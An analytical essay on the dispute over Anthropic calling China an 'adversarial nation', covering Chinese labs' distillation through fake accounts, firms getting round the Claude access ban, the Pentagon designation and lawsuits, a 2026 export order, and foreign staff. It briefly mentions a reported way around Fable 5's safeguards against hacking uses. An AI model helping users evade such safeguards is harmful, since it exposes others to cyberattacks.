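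After American agencies made similar accusations that month, China's commerce ministry called them groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral and common technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) had already quoted Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic calls "widely used and legitimate". But its reply does not address the fake accounts, and even Yao, who objects to Anthropic's rhetoric, considers the crudest form of distillation unethical.

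It is much less clear how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic claims that their rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but does not measure how large a part. DeepSeek, the lab that had alarmed Washington most, accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or under 1%. That count doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained, because a small number of exchanges can be valuable, especially if they capture a model's reasoning. Amodei had credited DeepSeek a year earlier with "genuine and impressive innovations".

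Most of this looks like companies cheating to catch up with a competitor. The exception is Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to avoid such subjects. That connects a lab's work to the state's demands, though Chinese labs have to satisfy the censors whether or not they agree with them.

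### Getting round the rule

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still accessing Claude. Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had used cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries to do so, according to now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*. Five ByteDance employees said that their company did not help anyone obtain Claude but had begun to reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing more accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Hale (2026) reports in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that Alibaba imposed the ban after it emerged that the tool was checking whether users were in China.

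These reports confirm that foreign subsidiaries were used to get access to Claude, and show that the rule had not stopped this ten months later. An ownership test also does little to stop an engineer with a personal subscription. The engineers apparently wanted a good programming assistant. None of these reports describes a Chinese subsidiary passing Claude's work to the army, which was the most serious danger in the September statement. Semafor cites reporting that many Chinese companies help the military adopt advanced technology, so the fear is plausible, but that reporting is not about Claude.

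### The rule without the phrase

The distillation campaigns and the workarounds are good reasons to restrict access, and would be even if the companies came from a friendly country. The espionage campaign and China's record of surveillance are reasons to describe its government as hostile. None of this is a reason for Anthropic to write "nations" where it meant governments.

The best defence of the phrase is that the rule only makes sense if the Chinese government is in some way an adversary, and that a company turning away customers should tell them the real reason. This justifies saying something unwelcome about the government, which "companies subject to adversarial governments" would have done without weakening the policy. When Anthropic restated the restriction in February 2026, it said that it did not sell to China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries "for national security reasons",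 without calling China an adversary. Yao might have disliked these versions too, having objected to several statements and to how far Amodei took the subject.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Yao in public. Amodei denied animus three months after Yao's post. His denial would serve as an answer to such complaints, but it does not mention Yao. The September statement was still on Anthropic's website in the summer of 2026, with "adversarial nations like China" in its first paragraph.

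## What the dispute means for foreign-born staff

American AI labs depend heavily on researchers from abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated in other countries, according to Just Security's article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

The think tank MacroPolo earlier estimated that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions came from China. It identified researchers by their papers at leading conferences and counted them as Chinese if they took their first degree in China. This method would miss a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio and include a Korean who went to college in Beijing. The 38% figure also calls for some caution because Just Security gives it as the share of all researchers publishing at such conferences, which is a different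 group.

Neither figure describes a particular lab, because labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of its employees come from China, which the company called an adversary, though the number is unlikely to be small.

### Ownership and nationality

In September 2025, Anthropic argued, in reference to customers, that an authoritarian state can compel the companies it controls. Six months later, the Pentagon used a very similar argument against Anthropic.

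Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, defended the decision in a court declaration of 17 March. Among other things, he called Anthropic's Chinese employees a risk, because China's National Intelligence Law could require them to help its spies.

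The two arguments share a premise about the power of the Chinese state, and neither requires proof that anyone has received an order. Good intentions are irrelevant to both, so it is easy to move from distrusting a Chinese-owned firm to distrusting a Chinese engineer in San Francisco.

A company's owner has powers over it that a government does not have over a citizen abroad. A parent company in Hangzhou can dismiss a subsidiary's managers, demand its files and redirect its work, and the Chinese authorities have direct power over the parent. Beijing may still have some hold over a Chinese-born engineer in San Francisco through relatives, property or the wish to go home, but this varies greatly from person to person, and an employer can limit what any individual can copy or take away. A company's shareholders can also change, unlike a person's birthplace.

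Anthropic's ownership rule reflects this difference, but the company's wording was less careful. A lab can call a government an adversary without casting doubt on its own employees if it names the government, explains that the danger comes through control of companies, and states that it does not mean individuals. Amodei's essays do most of this, but the September statement did not mention the people from "adversarial nations" who worked for Anthropic.

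There is no sign that Michael got the idea from Anthropic. US officials have worried about the National Intelligence Law for years, and Michael had other complaints about the company. Still, the declaration was awkward for Anthropic. Six days earlier, its lawyers had described the company as "an American company committed to U.S. national security without ties to foreign adversaries" in a motion quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). That description is accurate only if employing Chinese citizens does not count as a tie to China.

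Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, responded to Michael's claim by saying that Anthropic is known for policing insider threats. Hammond's foundation filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so he is not neutral, but the Pentagon's own conduct supports his view. Its counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and almost certainly knew that the company employed foreigners. The clearance doesn't establish that every employee is trustworthy, though, and Hammond's defence may only partly reassure Chinese staff, since policing insiders means watching them.

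### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether Chinese staff make a company a security risk. Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The order discusses Michael's declaration at several points but never mentions the passage about Chinese employees.

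The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) lists the Pentagon's reasons as the court described them: Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses, its ability to change the model, and an executive's questions about a military operation. The reasons did not include foreign staff. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

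Both rulings are still relevant to the argument about language. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Chinese subsidiaries. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for people who set out to deceive.

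In California, the government argued that its label had done Anthropic no real harm, and pointed to the company's growing revenue. Lin disagreed, holding that an official designation as an "adversary" threatens a company's reputation. The label also took away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work, and Lin held that the two harms together entitled the company to a hearing before the label was applied. A Chinese employee who reads that China is an adversary loses no legal right and could not bring such a claim, because the Constitution restrains governments and doesn't limit what companies say. But Anthropic clearly understood how much the word can hurt when the government applied it to the company.

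### The order of 12 June 2026

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to supply its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States.

The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. If a French engineer in San Francisco used Fable 5, the law would treat Anthropic as having sent the model to France. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

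Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns that indirect use can count, such as when a company's internal software sends an employee's request to a controlled model that the employee did not choose. The order could therefore interfere with foreign researchers' ordinary programming at Anthropic as well as their work on the models themselves. It did not cover their American colleagues, so it could divide a research team by nationality.

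According to Anthropic, officials acted because they had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from using its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would also work on other companies' public models. The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 in the last full week of June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. The settlement covered only those two models, so the government could issue a similar order against another model from any lab.

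The order had little to do with how Anthropic talks about China. It treated British and Chinese researchers alike, and its stated reason was a security flaw. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best models from Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous its models were. Those warnings may well have made officials more willing to act.

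A company's description of China can offend its Chinese staff or make them doubt that they belong at the company, but the government can suddenly stop them from doing their jobs. Changing employers, as Yao did, escapes the first problem but not the second. According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, officials had considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models, and dropped the idea from an executive order in June only after the industry objected.

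### Vetting without exclusion

Just Security proposes a way to manage the risk without a ban. Defence contractors and chipmakers have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades under technology control plans, which set out who may see what and combine physical and computer security with training, staff screening and regular checks. AI labs would also need to log what employees ask an unreleased model and the model's answers, as well as which files employees open, because the model can produce controlled information on request.

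The amount of screening would depend on how much damage a person could do. Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance.

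The plan would still restrict some of the work Chinese citizens could do. The licence exceptions for nationals of partner countries do not cover them, so a lab might have to apply for a licence for each person and keep that person off the controlled work while waiting. American policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals to receive technical data about weapons. Just Security accepts that labs would probably have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, but not from general use of the models.

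This approach is much better than a ban, and it applies the distinction missing from Anthropic's statement because it depends on what a person can access and whom they deal with. But it would not be neutral in practice. The existing rules that guide it use regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals as criteria. An engineer who flies to Shanghai every New Year and phones home on Sundays would meet both, as would many other people from China who simply keep in touch with their parents.

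The proposal also does little to protect an employee's right to answer. California law lets workers request copies of certain background reports, and some security specialists say this makes it impossible to check for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government keep sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation, and that Congress override parts of the state law. An employee could then lose access to important work without learning why. Anthropic persuaded Lin that it should have seen the case against it before the government acted, and its staff would have good reason to want the same.

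### Whether the language costs a lab talent

Anthropic has had no general difficulty hiring. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the British firm Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, the year of the September statement, Anthropic hired 22 of them for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, whereas Yao had moved from Anthropic to DeepMind.

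These figures rule out a mass departure from Anthropic, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a lab hires 220 researchers in a year and loses ten. If five more had left because of its language on China, the ratio of hires to departures would still be nearly fifteen to one. The figures also leave out people who never applied. Fast growth raises the ratio too, because many of the staff have only just arrived.

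The published figures do not separate people by nationality or by their reasons for moving. Many other things affect such decisions. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about generous offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public.

There is little direct evidence that language about China drives people away. Yao gave it about 40% of the weight in deciding to leave, and was probably already considering it before the September statement. One anonymous former employee has reported unease at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that anyone left because of such language.

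Reports of researchers going back to China do not settle the question either. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of them and points to DeepSeek as proof that the best Chinese researchers no longer need an American employer to succeed. That is more a reason to go to China than to leave America. Beijing also recruits through state programmes such as Qiming. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would send many Chinese-born researchers home. That may yet happen, but Liu's report came out nine days before the order, so researchers were already returning before it. Yao himself left Anthropic for another American lab.

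A lab that uses hostile language probably loses some people, mostly ones it never hears from. Anthropic has been popular enough to manage without them, but a lab with fewer applicants would have to take the loss more seriously.

### What colleagues think

Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with calling China an adversarial nation. No staff survey or open letter has surfaced that would confirm or refute this. Anthropic's strong hiring is little evidence either way, since people can join a company while disliking one of its public statements.

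Lab employees sometimes take public positions. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. They were criticising the government in defence of a competitor, which is easier than criticising one's own employer. Signing would also have been riskier for someone whose right to live in the country depended on that government. Silence among Anthropic's Chinese staff could therefore mean agreement, indifference or caution.

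### What an employee who objects can do

Someone who stays keeps their salary, their shares and usually their visa, and can argue with the people who write the statements. If the company is as top-down as Yao described, arguing may not change much. Anthropic dropped the word "adversarial" when it restated its sales rule in February 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether anybody inside had asked for that.

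Leaving quietly is safer for the employee, who stays on good terms with former colleagues and avoids a political reputation in either country, which matters to people who may want to work in both. But it is less useful to others, because the company can attribute the departure to money and employees with the same doubts will not learn that someone shares them. If several people have left Anthropic over its language on China, most of them probably left quietly.

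Yao left and said why, which started a public argument that a private complaint would not have. Going public also meant he lost control of the story. Several English-language outlets presented his departure as being only about China, and confidentiality made it hard for him to correct that impression.

Either kind of departure can be expensive for the employee. American start-ups commonly make new employees wait a year before they own any of their promised shares. Yao resigned twelve days before completing a year at Anthropic. The terms of his contract are not public, but if they included the usual waiting period, he gave up all his promised shares. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

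A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country. Someone waiting for permanent residence may also have to repeat part of the process with the new employer. Yao's immigration status is not public, but his ten days between jobs would have been well within the limit. A junior engineer without another offer would take a much greater risk by publishing the same post.
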